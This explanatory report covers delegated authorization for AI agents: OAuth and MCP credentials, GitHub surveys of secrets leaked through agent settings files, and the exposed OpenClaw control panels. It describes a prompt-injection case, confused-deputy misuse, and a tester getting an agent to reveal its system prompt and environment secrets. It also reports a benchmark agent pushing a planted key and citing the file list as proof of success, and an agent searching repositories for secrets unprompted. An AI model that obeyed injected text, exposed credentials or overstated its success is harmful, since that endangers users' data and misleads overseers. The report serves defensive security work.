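# Delegated authorization for AI agents: how agents inherit, leak and misuse credentials

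## How an AI agent comes to hold credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening files, running queries, booking meetings or sending mail, and carries them out through tools. Most of these actions take place on systems that restrict access, so the agent needs credentials. A credential is anything that proves an identity or a right of access, such as a password, an API key or a token. Delegated authorization means giving an agent limited authority to act for a person or an organisation without handing over their identity.

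Most organisations do not yet work that way. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated their agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. Agents also added to the many software accounts that few people were monitoring. An analysis of 27 million such accounts, cited in the same report, found 144 for every human account. Unlike the older scripts behind those accounts, an agent chooses its actions while it runs, based on inputs that its developer never saw (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

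### One report, four secrets

Suppose a software company sets up an agent for one of its engineers, Maria. Every Friday the agent reads the week's changes in a private code repository, queries the customer database to count the customers those changes affect, and posts a summary in the team's chat.

To read the repository, the agent needs an access token from the code-hosting service. The database, an older system, requires a user name and password, which are often stored together in one line of settings. The chat service issues a separate token to each program that posts. If the company rents its language model from an AI provider, the agent needs a fourth credential to write Maria's report, an API key that the provider uses to bill the company.

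Before a service answers a request, authentication establishes who is making it, and authorization determines what that party may do. A code-hosting service can authenticate an agent and still refuse to let it delete anything. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, explains that authentication has two parts when an agent acts for a person. The agent software must prove what it is, and the person must prove who she is and show that she meant to delegate.

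Authorization does not carry over from one service to the next either. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. Maria's agent is allowed to read customer records and has a working connection to the chat service, but that does not give it the right to post the records there.

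### Passwords, keys and tokens

A password is a secret that a person shares with a service, and it normally gives access to everything the account can reach. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a developer or a program. It usually identifies an account or a project, and many keys work until someone cancels them.

Pasting a password into an AI agent creates the same problems as giving it to any other program. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind most "log in and allow access" screens, lists these problems. The program has to store the password, typically as readable text. It gets far more access than it needs, and the owner cannot limit that access to some of the data or to a certain period. The owner also cannot revoke one program's access without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one of them exposes everything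 the password protects.

An access token avoids most of this. An authorization server issues the token, a string that lets its holder use a service within stated limits. One limit is scope, the actions the token permits, such as reading repositories but not changing them. Another is expiry, the time after which the service refuses the token.

Short-lived access tokens would force Maria to log in repeatedly, so the server may also issue a refresh token. The program can use it only to get new access tokens, with the same scope or a narrower one, and sends it only to the authorization server, never to the service that holds the data. A stolen access token stops working when it expires, but a thief who has the refresh token, and whatever the program uses to identify itself, can keep getting new access tokens until the company revokes the refresh token.

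The term "bearer token" describes how a token works, not its purpose. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage*, define it as a token that anyone who possesses it can use exactly as any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. They therefore recommend lifetimes of an hour or less and tokens that only the intended service will accept. Their sample response from an authorization server contains an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds and a refresh token.

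### The OAuth flow

OAuth is the usual way to get such a token without sharing a password. Hardt's OAuth standard defines four roles. In the example, Maria is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The agent program is the client. The code-hosting company runs an authorization server, which issues tokens, and a resource server, which holds the code.

1. The agent program sends Maria's browser to the authorization server with a request that lists the scopes it needs.
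2. Maria logs in there, reads which program wants which access, and approves or refuses. This is the consent step.
3. The authorization server sends her browser back to the program with a temporary code.
4. The program presents the code to the authorization server directly and receives an access token, sometimes with a refresh token.
5. The program attaches the access token to each request, and the resource server checks it before it answers.

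Maria sends her password only to the authorization server. Exchanging a code for the access token keeps the token out of her browser. The language model doesn't need to be involved, because the ordinary software around it can run the whole process without giving the model the token.

OAuth also lets a program get a token without involving a user. The program authenticates with its own credentials, and the token covers resources the program controls or access that someone arranged beforehand. Nightly backup jobs and many agents work this way.

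The user consents before the agent decides what to do, though. Maria approved "read repositories" without knowing which files the agent would open three Fridays later. According to South's white paper, the current OAuth framework works well for agents inside one organisation while the user is present, and less well when they cross organisational boundaries or work for hours unattended.

### Tool connections and the Model Context Protocol

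Developers once wrote a separate connector for every pairing of an AI application and a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces those connectors with a common one. A developer exposes data or functions through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as an MCP client, according to *Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic's announcement of the standard. Maria's agent might use one MCP server for the repository and another for the database.

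South notes that MCP's first design did not include authentication. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which sets out the July 2026 version, still makes authorization optional. If the MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges text with it directly, the server should take its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings the machine passes to the program. If the connection runs over the web, the OAuth flow should apply. A client without a token gets a refusal that points it to the right authorization server. Its token request must specify which MCP server the token is for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other server.

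So two connections that look alike to Maria can use very different credentials. One may use an hour-long token that she approved in a browser, and the other a database password that nobody has changed since the database was created. An MCP server for a code-hosting service also has to log in to that service. MCP had not fully standardised this step when South wrote, and developers often built their own solutions. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, likewise stresses that a typical deployment involves more parties than a user and an application.

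### Impersonation, service accounts and delegation

The same agent can do the same work under three different arrangements, and the choice decides what anyone can find out later.

In impersonation, the agent acts with Maria's own credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the internet standard that defines the term, describes an impersonator as a party that has another's rights in some context and can't be distinguished from them there. The standard allows an impersonation token to be narrow in scope, short-lived or even limited to a single use. Those limits reduce the damage a misused token can do, but the log still records the agent's actions as Maria's.

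A service account is an account that belongs to a program. If twenty engineers use an agent that has its own service account, the log shows the agent but not which engineer made the request. The account also needs enough access for all twenty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that developers often create long-lived credentials for service accounts, embed them in configuration and grant permissions that nobody reviews. This results in standing access, which remains active even when no task needs it.

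In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and presents a token that names both parties. The standard by Jones and colleagues provides an "act" (actor) field for this. A token for Maria's agent would list Maria as the subject and the agent as the actor, and the service could check the rights of both.

| Arrangement | What the agent presents | Entry in the database log | What the log leaves open |
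|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Maria's own password, session or token | "maria read customers" | Whether Maria or the agent did it |
| Service account | The agent's own password or key | "report-agent read customers" | Who wanted it done |
| Delegation | A token with Maria as subject and the agent as actor | "report-agent, for maria, read customers" | Whether Maria intended this particular query |

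Many real deployments don't fit neatly into one row. An ordinary OAuth token can carry an identifier for the client program as well as for the user, so a service that records both has some trace of the agent. But South observes that a client identifier is often the only identity an agent has, and it reveals nothing about the model, its version or the particular running copy.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent research has converged on delegated authority as the central element of agent identity. But technical standards lag behind this research. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft proposal for a standard, that existing specifications contain the "act" field but no consistent way to apply it across the types of token in use.

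### Where the credentials end up

An agent most commonly gets credentials from its configuration, the files and settings that tell it which tools to use and how to log in to them. A developer setting up a database connection, for example, pastes the password into a configuration file. That file is then copied with the project to colleagues, backups and other machines.

Environment variables, the named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts, keep the secret out of the file but do not hide it from the agent. Programs that the agent launches usually inherit the same values, and an agent that can run commands can print them.

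With an OAuth tool connection, the software around the model stores the token and attaches it to requests, so the token need never appear in the conversation context, the text that the model reads. A credential is less safe in the context because the model can repeat it in a summary, a bug report or a message. Credentials can easily get there when a user pastes a password into the chat to save time, or when the agent, diagnosing a fault, opens a settings file that contains a key. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, and a secret in those notes can resurface weeks later in an unrelated task. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) counts such memory, with its usage histories and personal knowledge bases, among the places where a user's private resources are stored.

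Agents also receive credentials from other agents. Maria's agent might pass the database work to a specialist agent, along with a token for the job. This creates a delegation chain from a person to an agent to further agents. Otsuka and colleagues treat it as a defining constraint that each step may narrow the authority but never widen it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible when one agent asks another to delete a file. It recommends logging every hand-over, with the calling agent's identity, the task, the token used, the time and the outcome. Logging the token itself is risky, because anyone who can read the log can use a live bearer token. The guide's sample record stores the list of scopes instead, which is better practice.

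A credential broker holds the credential and makes the call, so the agent only submits a request and never holds the secret. Zhou and Zhang describe one such design, SUDP, in which the user approves a standard description of an operation and a custodian with the credentials carries out only the operation that matches. Without such a check, a broker protects only the secret, and an agent that never sees the database password can still request the wrong query.

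### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An agent may issue the wrong query because of prompt injection, which means it follows text in material it reads as if that text were an instruction. Suppose an outsider files a bug report in a public part of Maria's repository, and one sentence in it tells AI tools to include customer addresses in their reply. If the agent complies, it does so with its own valid credentials, so the outsider doesn't need to steal any.

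The weakness comes from how language models process text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews a proposal based on the observation that a model processes tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of material, although their consequences for security differ greatly. The model processes a bug report the same way. Zhou and Zhang give the rule that a defender has to enforce from outside the model, which is that information may influence a decision without granting authority. Under this rule, an agent can use a bug report to learn which button is broken but cannot treat it as approval to disclose customer data.

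The underlying fault is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 essay by Hardy, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had given a compiler permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output. When a user named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

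The compiler had the right to write to the billing file, though the user who ran it did not. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both its makers and whoever ran it, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. The engineers first added a command for switching between the two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are objects that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. To have the compiler write to the billing file, the user would then have needed to supply a capability that he did not have.

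A confused deputy is a program whose authority can be used by someone who lacks that authority. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, applies the idea to an agent that runs database queries for people with fewer rights than its own. This can happen without prompt injection. If Maria's agent has a service account with access to the customer database and answers anyone in the team's chat, a colleague without that access can ask it for a customer's address.

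OWASP recommends limiting the agent's rights and checking whether the person behind each request is allowed to make it. A delegation token makes that check possible. The check would stop the colleague, but not the hostile sentence in the bug report. In that case the agent is working for Maria, who is allowed to read customer addresses, and the request that the sentence triggers reaches the database under her name.

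### Least privilege

The defence in that case is to give the agent fewer rights than Maria has, following the principle of least privilege, which says that a program should hold only the permissions its task requires. Maria's agent needs a token that reads one repository, a database account that can count customers but not list their addresses, and a chat token for a single channel. With only these, the bug report can't expose customer addresses even if it fools the model, because none of the agent's credentials can retrieve them. Zero trust, which checks each request for a resource and grants no access based on network location, relies on the same principle.

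MCP's rules support granting access gradually. A client should start with the scopes that the server names for the request at hand. If the agent later attempts something that needs more access, the server should refuse and state which scope is missing, and the client can then ask the user for it. If the server names no scopes at first, the client falls back to requesting every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to be minimal, so the protection depends on whether whoever wrote the list kept it that way.

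A harder problem is that nobody knows in advance exactly what an agent will need. Maria states a goal and the agent finds a route to it. Zhou and Zhang stress that different routes call for different permissions. The agent could analyse the records on the company's own machines, or send them to an outside service, which amounts to disclosing them. An agent with too few permissions has to stop for approval, while one with enough for every route holds rights that most runs never use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* describes one response, which is to give each task a short-lived identity instead of giving each agent a permanent one. The US standards agency, NIST, had not settled on an answer by February 2026. Its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked industry whether an agent's identifying information should be fixed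 or last only as long as a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke the agent's keys.

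## Secrets in published agent configuration files: the GitHub surveys of 2026

Developers publish a lot of agent configuration by accident. Most of them manage their code with Git, which keeps a project's files and their full history in a repository, with each set of changes saved as a commit. Many then push, or upload, their repositories to GitHub, the largest code hosting service, where anyone can read the public ones. A configuration file in the project folder is uploaded with the code unless Git is set to skip it.

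Three security companies surveyed GitHub for leaked secrets in 2026. Apiiro looked for one settings file that a popular coding agent writes, Hush Security looked at the files that connect agents to MCP servers, and GitGuardian counted secrets of every kind in public commits. All three sell products that protect code, secrets or machine identities, so they benefit from reporting large numbers. Their counts are still useful, but each percentage depends on what the company counted and what it divided by.

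### How a saved approval leaks a password

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a developer's computer and asks permission before running most of them. Suppose Maria uses it to answer a question about the customer database.

1. The agent proposes a command that logs in to the database. The password is part of the command, because Maria pasted it into the chat earlier.
2. Claude Code shows her the command and asks for permission. She has answered such questions all morning, the problem known as approval fatigue, and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again".
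3. Claude Code saves a rule that lets it run the command without asking next time. The rule goes into `.claude/settings.local.json`, a plain text file in the project folder.
4. The rule contains either a pattern, such as any command that runs the project's tests, or one exact command. An exact command brings the password with it.
5. Someone commits the whole folder and pushes it to a public repository.

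*How to prevent leaks from Claude Code's 'Don't ask again' file*, by the hosting company GitLab, shows two kinds of saved rule. One covers every variation of a test command and contains nothing sensitive. The other contains a complete web request, including a dummy access token. According to iTnews, in *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*, Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with two current Anthropic models and attributed it to Claude Code, the software around the model, so switching to another Claude model would not stop it.

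To keep the settings file out of Git, Claude Code adds it to the user's global ignore list when it first writes the file in a Git repository, according to Anthropic's documentation as described in MeNow's *Claude Code*. Git skips any file on an ignore list. The global list applies to one user on one computer, while the project's own list, `.gitignore`, is a file in the repository, so everyone who copies the repository gets it.

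If Maria copies the project folder to a second laptop, she copies the settings file but not the ignore rule. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports Apiiro's finding that the rule also fails to protect files that have already been committed and folders that become repositories only later.

Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the program sets git to ignore the file when creating it, so people must have created and committed the exposed copies by hand. Apiiro also found that Claude co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories (49%), which casts doubt on his explanation. A co-author line shows that the agent took part in the commit, but not whether the developer told it to include everything in the folder.

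### 104,185 copies of one file

Apiiro's survey, published on 5 November 2026, found 104,185 copies of the settings file in 103,617 public repositories. Of those copies, 1,122 (1.1%) held at least one secret.

The 1,122 files held 1,379 distinct secrets. More than a third gave direct access to a database, including 379 database passwords and 122 service-role keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. Another 43 were logins for public servers, some with full administrator rights, and 23 were keys for Amazon's cloud. Most files belonged to individual developers, but 63 organisations were also affected, among them a database vendor whose own cloud key was exposed and a software agency with an exposed live-payments token for Square.

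Apiiro's larger and more quoted figure, 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, comes from a wider search that also covered older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and saved transcripts of agent sessions. Many of those secrets were never in the 104,185 files, so dividing 2,539 by 104,185 would give a meaningless rate. The 1,379 and the 2,539 also overlap, so they can't be added.

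Apiiro's researchers judged the credentials by format and context, without trying to use them. One organisation they notified confirmed that its key had been live.

Lakera, a security firm owned by Check Point, had already found the same settings file in packages on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download each other's code. It described the scan in *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys*. Of the roughly 46,500 packages scanned, 428 contained the file, and 33 of those files held credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026).

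That is one file in 13, seven times Apiiro's rate for the same file. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with only 33 cases. People who publish packages may handle more credentials than the average GitHub user, or the two firms may have defined "secret" differently. Finding out would require both sets of files.

### Keys in MCP configuration

Unlike a settings file that lists approvals, an MCP configuration file has a place for a credential, because the MCP server it describes must log in to the service behind it. According to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), this credential is so often a long-lived API key because many services that people want to connect do not support OAuth. The AI application usually reads the key from a configuration file and passes it to the server through an environment variable or a command-line argument. The security firm saw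 this in the official MCP servers for Google Maps, GitLab and the Postgres database.

The first large measurement came from the security company Astrix. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) collected 5,205 GitHub repositories and used a language model to analyze each one's README, the file that explains how to install and run a program. According to the analysis, 88% of the servers needed credentials. About 53% used static API keys or personal access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model could not determine the type for 26.4%. Among servers with a known credential type, about six in seven used static keys or tokens.

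Skverer names several of the study's limits. The language model probably misjudged whether some servers needed a credential. GitHub's search returns only the first 1,000 results per query, and Skverer sorted them by popularity, so obscure servers are under-represented. The most important limit is that the study relied on READMEs, which are instructions. Astrix measured what servers require users to supply and did not look for leaked keys.

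GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) attributes part of the problem to setup instructions. It describes guides for popular MCP servers that show the key typed directly into the configuration file, and Postgres examples that include the full user name and password. GitGuardian's scanners found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub during 2025, of which 2,117 worked when the company checked them.

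Hush Security's survey of September 2026 measured how often people write credentials directly into coding agents' configuration files. Help Net Security's *Hardcoded MCP credentials found in public GitHub files* describes the method. Researchers searched public repositories for the configuration filenames that major coding agents use, and analysed about 82,000 files. They sorted the credential slots, the settings and login headers where a credential belongs, by what each contained. Some held a reference to an environment variable or a secret store, some told the program to ask the user, and some were empty or held a placeholder. In 12% of the slots, the credential itself was written out.

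Of the keys that Hush found, 24% were of types that are broad in scope and never expire by design. Among those whose scope Hush could classify, 53% gave access to a whole organisation, account, workspace or database. By contrast, Maria's token lasts an hour and gives access to a single repository.

Hush did not try the credentials either, so some may no longer work. It calls its figures lower bounds because GitHub's code search covers only each repository's main branch, leaves out copies that other users have made, and caps the results of each query. That is true of the number of leaked keys but not of the 12%, because literal keys could be either more or less common in the slots that the search missed.

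### Files, slots, repositories and commits

GitGuardian's main figure is 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Only a small part of them came from agent configuration.

| Survey | What it searched | Denominator | Result | Did the surveyor test the secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrix, 2025 | READMEs of MCP servers | About 5,200 repositories | 53% of servers use static keys | Collected none |
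| Apiiro, 2026 | Claude Code's local settings file | 104,185 files | 1.1% of files hold a secret | No |
| Hush, 2026 | MCP configuration files | Credential slots in about 82,000 files | 12% of slots hold a literal secret | No |
| GitGuardian, 2026 | All public commits of 2025 | 1.94 billion commits | About 15 secrets per 1,000 commits | For some types |

The rates in this table for MCP files and Claude Code's settings file have different denominators, so they don't show that MCP files are eleven times as leaky. Hush counted only places meant for credentials, while Apiiro counted every copy of a file that usually contains nothing secret. Suppose ten configuration files have five credential slots each, and six of the 50 slots hold a literal secret. The rate is 12% of slots, but those six secrets could be in two files or spread over six, so either 20% or 60% of the files could leak. Counting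 by repository complicates the comparison further, since one repository can contain several such files and a single commit can change all of them.

GitGuardian has revised its own counts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cites the company's earlier count of 23.8 million secrets for 2024 and cautions that it is a vendor's measurement, not a census. The total depends on which formats the detectors recognize, what they treat as a secret and how they handle duplicates. For its 2026 report, GitGuardian improved its filter for false alarms and reprocessed the data back to 2021, which lowered the 2024 figure to about 21 million. Measured against the old figure, growth in 2025 would have been about 21% instead of 34%.

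### Do agents leak more, or do people commit more code?

Public commits grew by 43% in 2025, faster than leaked secrets. GitGuardian's figures imply that the leak rate fell slightly, from about 15.7 secrets per 1,000 commits in 2024 to 14.8 in 2025, so the growth in commits is enough to account for the whole rise in leaks.

Commits that named Claude Code as co-author were 0.4% of those GitGuardian scanned but accounted for 0.9% of the leaks, or roughly 260,000 secrets. Even if none of these would have leaked without Claude Code, they would directly explain less than 4% of the year's increase. But agents may also have added to the leaks indirectly, by contributing to the large rise in commits. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* argues from the same data that faster coding creates credentials faster and that no single assistant is unusually prone to leaking them.

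GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits on public GitHub. From April, however, Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones, and most of the difference disappears when leaks are counted per line of code. The higher rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent is more likely to leak secrets than a person writing the same amount of code, but it still matters in practice because reviewers have about twice as much to check in each commit.

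In GitGuardian's monthly data, secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits peaked at 31 in August, 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, level with the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. Claude Code and human commits had also become similar in length by the end of the year, which could account for some of the fall.

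These monthly figures do not fit the annual one. A rate of 3.2% is 32 per 1,000, and a yearly average can't be higher than the worst month. About a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, when the rate was 13 per 1,000, so the annual average could be at most 27 per 1,000. GitGuardian may have counted commits in one calculation and secrets in the other. The data support no estimate more precise than "roughly double."

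By contrast, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an independent study, found fewer hardcoded credentials in the work of coding agents as a group than in that of people. It compared pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject, from five agents and from people. The odds of a hardcoded credential in an agent's pull request were about a quarter of those for a human one (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). Rates varied widely by agent, with suspected credentials in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor, compared with 2.2% of the human ones.

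Both studies found that Claude Code leaked somewhat more than people did, but the second does not support the wider claim that agents in general leak more. Pull requests are a favourable sample, though, because developers expect someone else to read them, which they don't expect when pushing a weekend prototype to a personal repository.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, shows how an agent can publish a secret. In one task, the agent must finish a healthcare machine-learning project that contains planted fake credentials and push it to GitLab. The task does not mention secrets. The agent printed a settings file, identified Amazon cloud credentials in it, judged them "not relevant" and moved on. Later it read a script with another key written into it, and treated the key as something the script needed in order to run. Hundreds of steps later it pushed the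 project, including the key, without checking for secrets, and took the complete list of files as proof of success.

### Why scanners miss a typed password

A secret scanner reads files and flags strings that look like credentials. Many providers begin their keys with a fixed prefix, which the scanner can match. For keys without a known prefix, it can measure how random a string looks, usually by its Shannon entropy. This is the sum of −p × log₂ p over each distinct character, where p is that character's share of the string, and it is measured in bits per character.

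A random key of 40 letters and digits usually has a Shannon entropy between 4.5 and 5 bits per character. The password "sunshine" scores 2.5, and no eight-character string can score above 3, however random it is. A scanner threshold low enough to catch short passwords would also flag many ordinary words.

A password typed inside a command has no prefix and little randomness, so it can be identified only by the word before it or its position. Apiiro ran two widely used scanners on its 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643, with 300 flagged by both. Neither flagged the remaining 215, or 19%. A team that runs only Gitleaks would miss 50% of the files, and one that runs only TruffleHog would miss 43%. The true miss rates may be higher, since the 1,122 files don't include secrets that Apiiro's own method overlooked.

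Hush found the same weakness in MCP files, where 55% of the literal credentials had no format that identifies a vendor. Many were tokens that follow no public pattern because they were for companies' internal MCP servers. Hush had to judge these from the name of the setting and the value's length and mix of characters.

Existing secret detectors look for strings in source code, so they do not cover every place a credential can leak. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of the add-on instructions that developers write for agents, points out that a credential can also sit in an ordinary English sentence or in a program's printed output, which then enters the model's context.

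### Why deleting the line does not help

Git keeps a snapshot of the project at each commit. If Maria adds a password in commit 40 and removes it in commit 41, anyone with a copy of the repository can still read it in commit 40. Hush looked for removed secrets in the history of 7,681 configurations, checking up to seven earlier versions of each. In 243 of them, or 3.2%, an older version contained a secret that someone had since removed from the file.

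The percentage probably understates the problem. Hush started from files still on the main branch, so its sample excludes files that developers deleted after a leak. GitLab notes that Apiiro found hundreds of secrets that remained only in the history of deleted files.

Erasing a repository's history may not remove a secret either. In 2024 the security company Aqua showed that hosting platforms can keep commits reachable after a developer overwrites or deletes them. Most scanners check only what an ordinary copy of the repository contains and so miss almost 18% of secrets, according to Help Net Security's *Developer errors lead to long-term exposure of sensitive data in Git repos* (2024).

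AI agents have made it easier to search old versions of a repository for secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test in which GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a repository, some in old commits and side branches, and gave an AI agent access to it. The agent found eight in every run in which it investigated, including one that a developer had supposedly removed in the next commit. It began looking for secrets within 13 seconds, even when nobody had asked it to.

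### Which fixes work

Once someone has copied a secret, the only fix is to rotate it. This means issuing a new credential and cancelling the old one, so that every copy of the old one stops working. Apiiro advises rotating every credential the file has ever held, then tidying the repository.

Many owners of leaked keys do not revoke them. Of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. GitGuardian's explanation is that teams have copied the same key into build systems, other repositories and software images, and fear that cancelling it will break something they have forgotten. A team therefore needs to find out which programs use a key before rotating it. Afterwards it should check the logs for accounts or new keys that an intruder may have created, because those survive the rotation.

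Ignore rules prevent future leaks if they are in the project's own `.gitignore`, where one line protects every copy of the repository. GitLab customers on paid plans can also have the server reject any push that adds the settings file. Neither measure affects a file that Git already tracks, so a team must first remove it from tracking.

GitGuardian recommends keeping MCP configuration files out of version control, but Micha Rave, Hush's chief executive, says they are meant to be committed so that a team can share its tool connections, and that only the secret should stay out. Rave's position suits a shared project better, because a colleague who doesn't receive the file will have to rebuild it and may well copy the example from the setup guide, including the key.

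A configuration file is safe to share when it refers to a credential by name and the program looks up the value at startup. Jim Christian's *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a developer's account of his own Claude Code settings, compares two versions of one command. In the first, the key is typed into the command, and Claude Code saves the key with it in a rule. In the second, the developer has already set the key as an environment variable, so the saved rule doesn't contain it.

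A secret store, or vault, goes further by keeping the value in a protected central service. Astrix released a free tool that fetches the secret from Amazon's vault and starts the MCP server with it. This keeps the key out of configuration files, although it is still present in the running server's environment. Skverer acknowledges that the tool does not change the key's scope or lifetime.

The maker of the tool can protect users who don't know about the problem. Claude Code's users had reported the saved secrets since August 2025, more than a year before Apiiro's survey. Cherny said that Anthropic would try out basic secret scanning and would try to make auto mode, which replaces hand-kept approval rules, catch commands that contain secrets. He agreed with a reader that the same exposure could occur in auto mode. Scanning would also miss typed passwords, as existing scanners do. GitHub (2026)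 already lets coding agents check changes for secrets before a commit, but an agent runs the check only when its instructions call for it.

Two simpler changes would not depend on recognising secrets. Claude Code could save command patterns, which Apiiro already advises users to approve, instead of exact commands. It could also write its ignore rule into the project's `.gitignore`, which GitLab's guide says it should have been doing all along.

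## Exposed OpenClaw control panels and the ATLAS codes for credential access

An agent's credentials can also leak from the running agent, even if no copy of them is on GitHub. In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester and founder of the security firm Dvuln, found hundreds of control panels for the personal AI agent OpenClaw that anyone on the internet could reach. Some let any visitor see the agent's keys and tokens and give it orders.

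MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes catalogues of attack techniques that security teams use as a shared vocabulary. Its *ATLAS* (2026), which covers attacks against AI systems, lists the exposed OpenClaw control panels as case AML.CS0048. ATLAS has separate codes for stealing credentials from an agent's settings, from the data its tools reach and from the documents it searches.

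### What the panels exposed

Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as an open-source assistant that runs on the owner's computer, manages the inbox and calendar, runs programs, browses the web and connects to chat apps such as Signal and Discord. It can act without waiting for a request. Peter Steinberger, a software engineer, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. It later became OpenClaw.

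Most of those connections need a credential. OpenClaw kept them in plain text in a configuration file, and its control panel, a web page for managing the agent, displayed the file. Across the open panels, O'Reilly found:

- Anthropic API keys, which let the holder use Anthropic's models at the owner's expense
- Telegram bot tokens, which control the account through which the agent sends and receives messages
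- Slack OAuth credentials, which give access to a team's chat within the scopes the owner approved
- Signal device-linking addresses, which can pair another device with the owner's account

In a post on Twitter/X that Krebs on Security describes, O'Reilly warned that an intruder could read months of private messages and attachments and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. The intruder could send data out through the agent's existing connections, where it would look like normal traffic, and could delete messages or change replies before the owner saw them.

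The panel also had a chat window, through which O'Reilly got the agent to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that shape its behaviour, and to print its environment variables, which held secrets for other services. On at least one installation the agent ran commands as root, the account with unlimited rights. It ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of the machine, so root access there did not give control of the whole computer. But a container does not protect credentials that an intruder has already read, because a stolen Slack token works from any computer.

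### How strangers got in

Bitdefender, a security company, blames a common server configuration mistake. OpenClaw automatically approved some connections from its own machine, assuming that only the owner could make them. Some owners had put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine. A stranger's request then appeared local, and OpenClaw approved it. This let O'Reilly enter some panels even though their owners had turned on authentication.

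Published counts of unauthenticated OpenClaw instances differ widely. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)*, a blog post, quotes O'Reilly, from an article by the journalist Connor Jones, as saying that eight of the instances he had examined by hand had no authentication and the rest had varying levels of protection. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong, gives more than 900 unauthenticated instances, but it may have counted every reachable panel as an open one. O'Reilly's figure is better evidence of what a visitor could do because he checked the panels himself, but a rate can't be calculated from it without the number he examined.

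Later counts are larger. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* reports more than 40,000 reachable instances in 82 countries, about 15,200 of which had flaws that would let an attacker run programs on the machine. Neither number measures how many instances leaked credentials, since a reachable panel may still require a login, and Bitdefender notes that many owners had secured theirs properly.

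### How ATLAS is built

ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and gives each step a code. Every code begins with AML, for adversarial machine learning, so T0083 is short for AML.T0083.

| Part of ATLAS | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | What the attacker wants at one stage | TA0013, Credential Access |
| Technique | A method for getting it | T0083, Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
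| Sub-technique | A narrower form of a technique | T0091.000, Application Access Token |
| Maturity | The level of evidence that attackers can or do use the technique | Demonstrated |
| Mitigation | A measure that makes techniques harder or less harmful | M0027, Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration |
| Case study | One attack or test, told as a series of coded steps | CS0048, the OpenClaw panels |

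The same technique can serve different tactics. MITRE files T0053, AI Agent Tool Invocation, under Privilege Escalation in the OpenClaw case because O'Reilly used the agent's tools to act as root. MITRE files the same technique under Execution in another case, where an agent's tool read files for an attacker.

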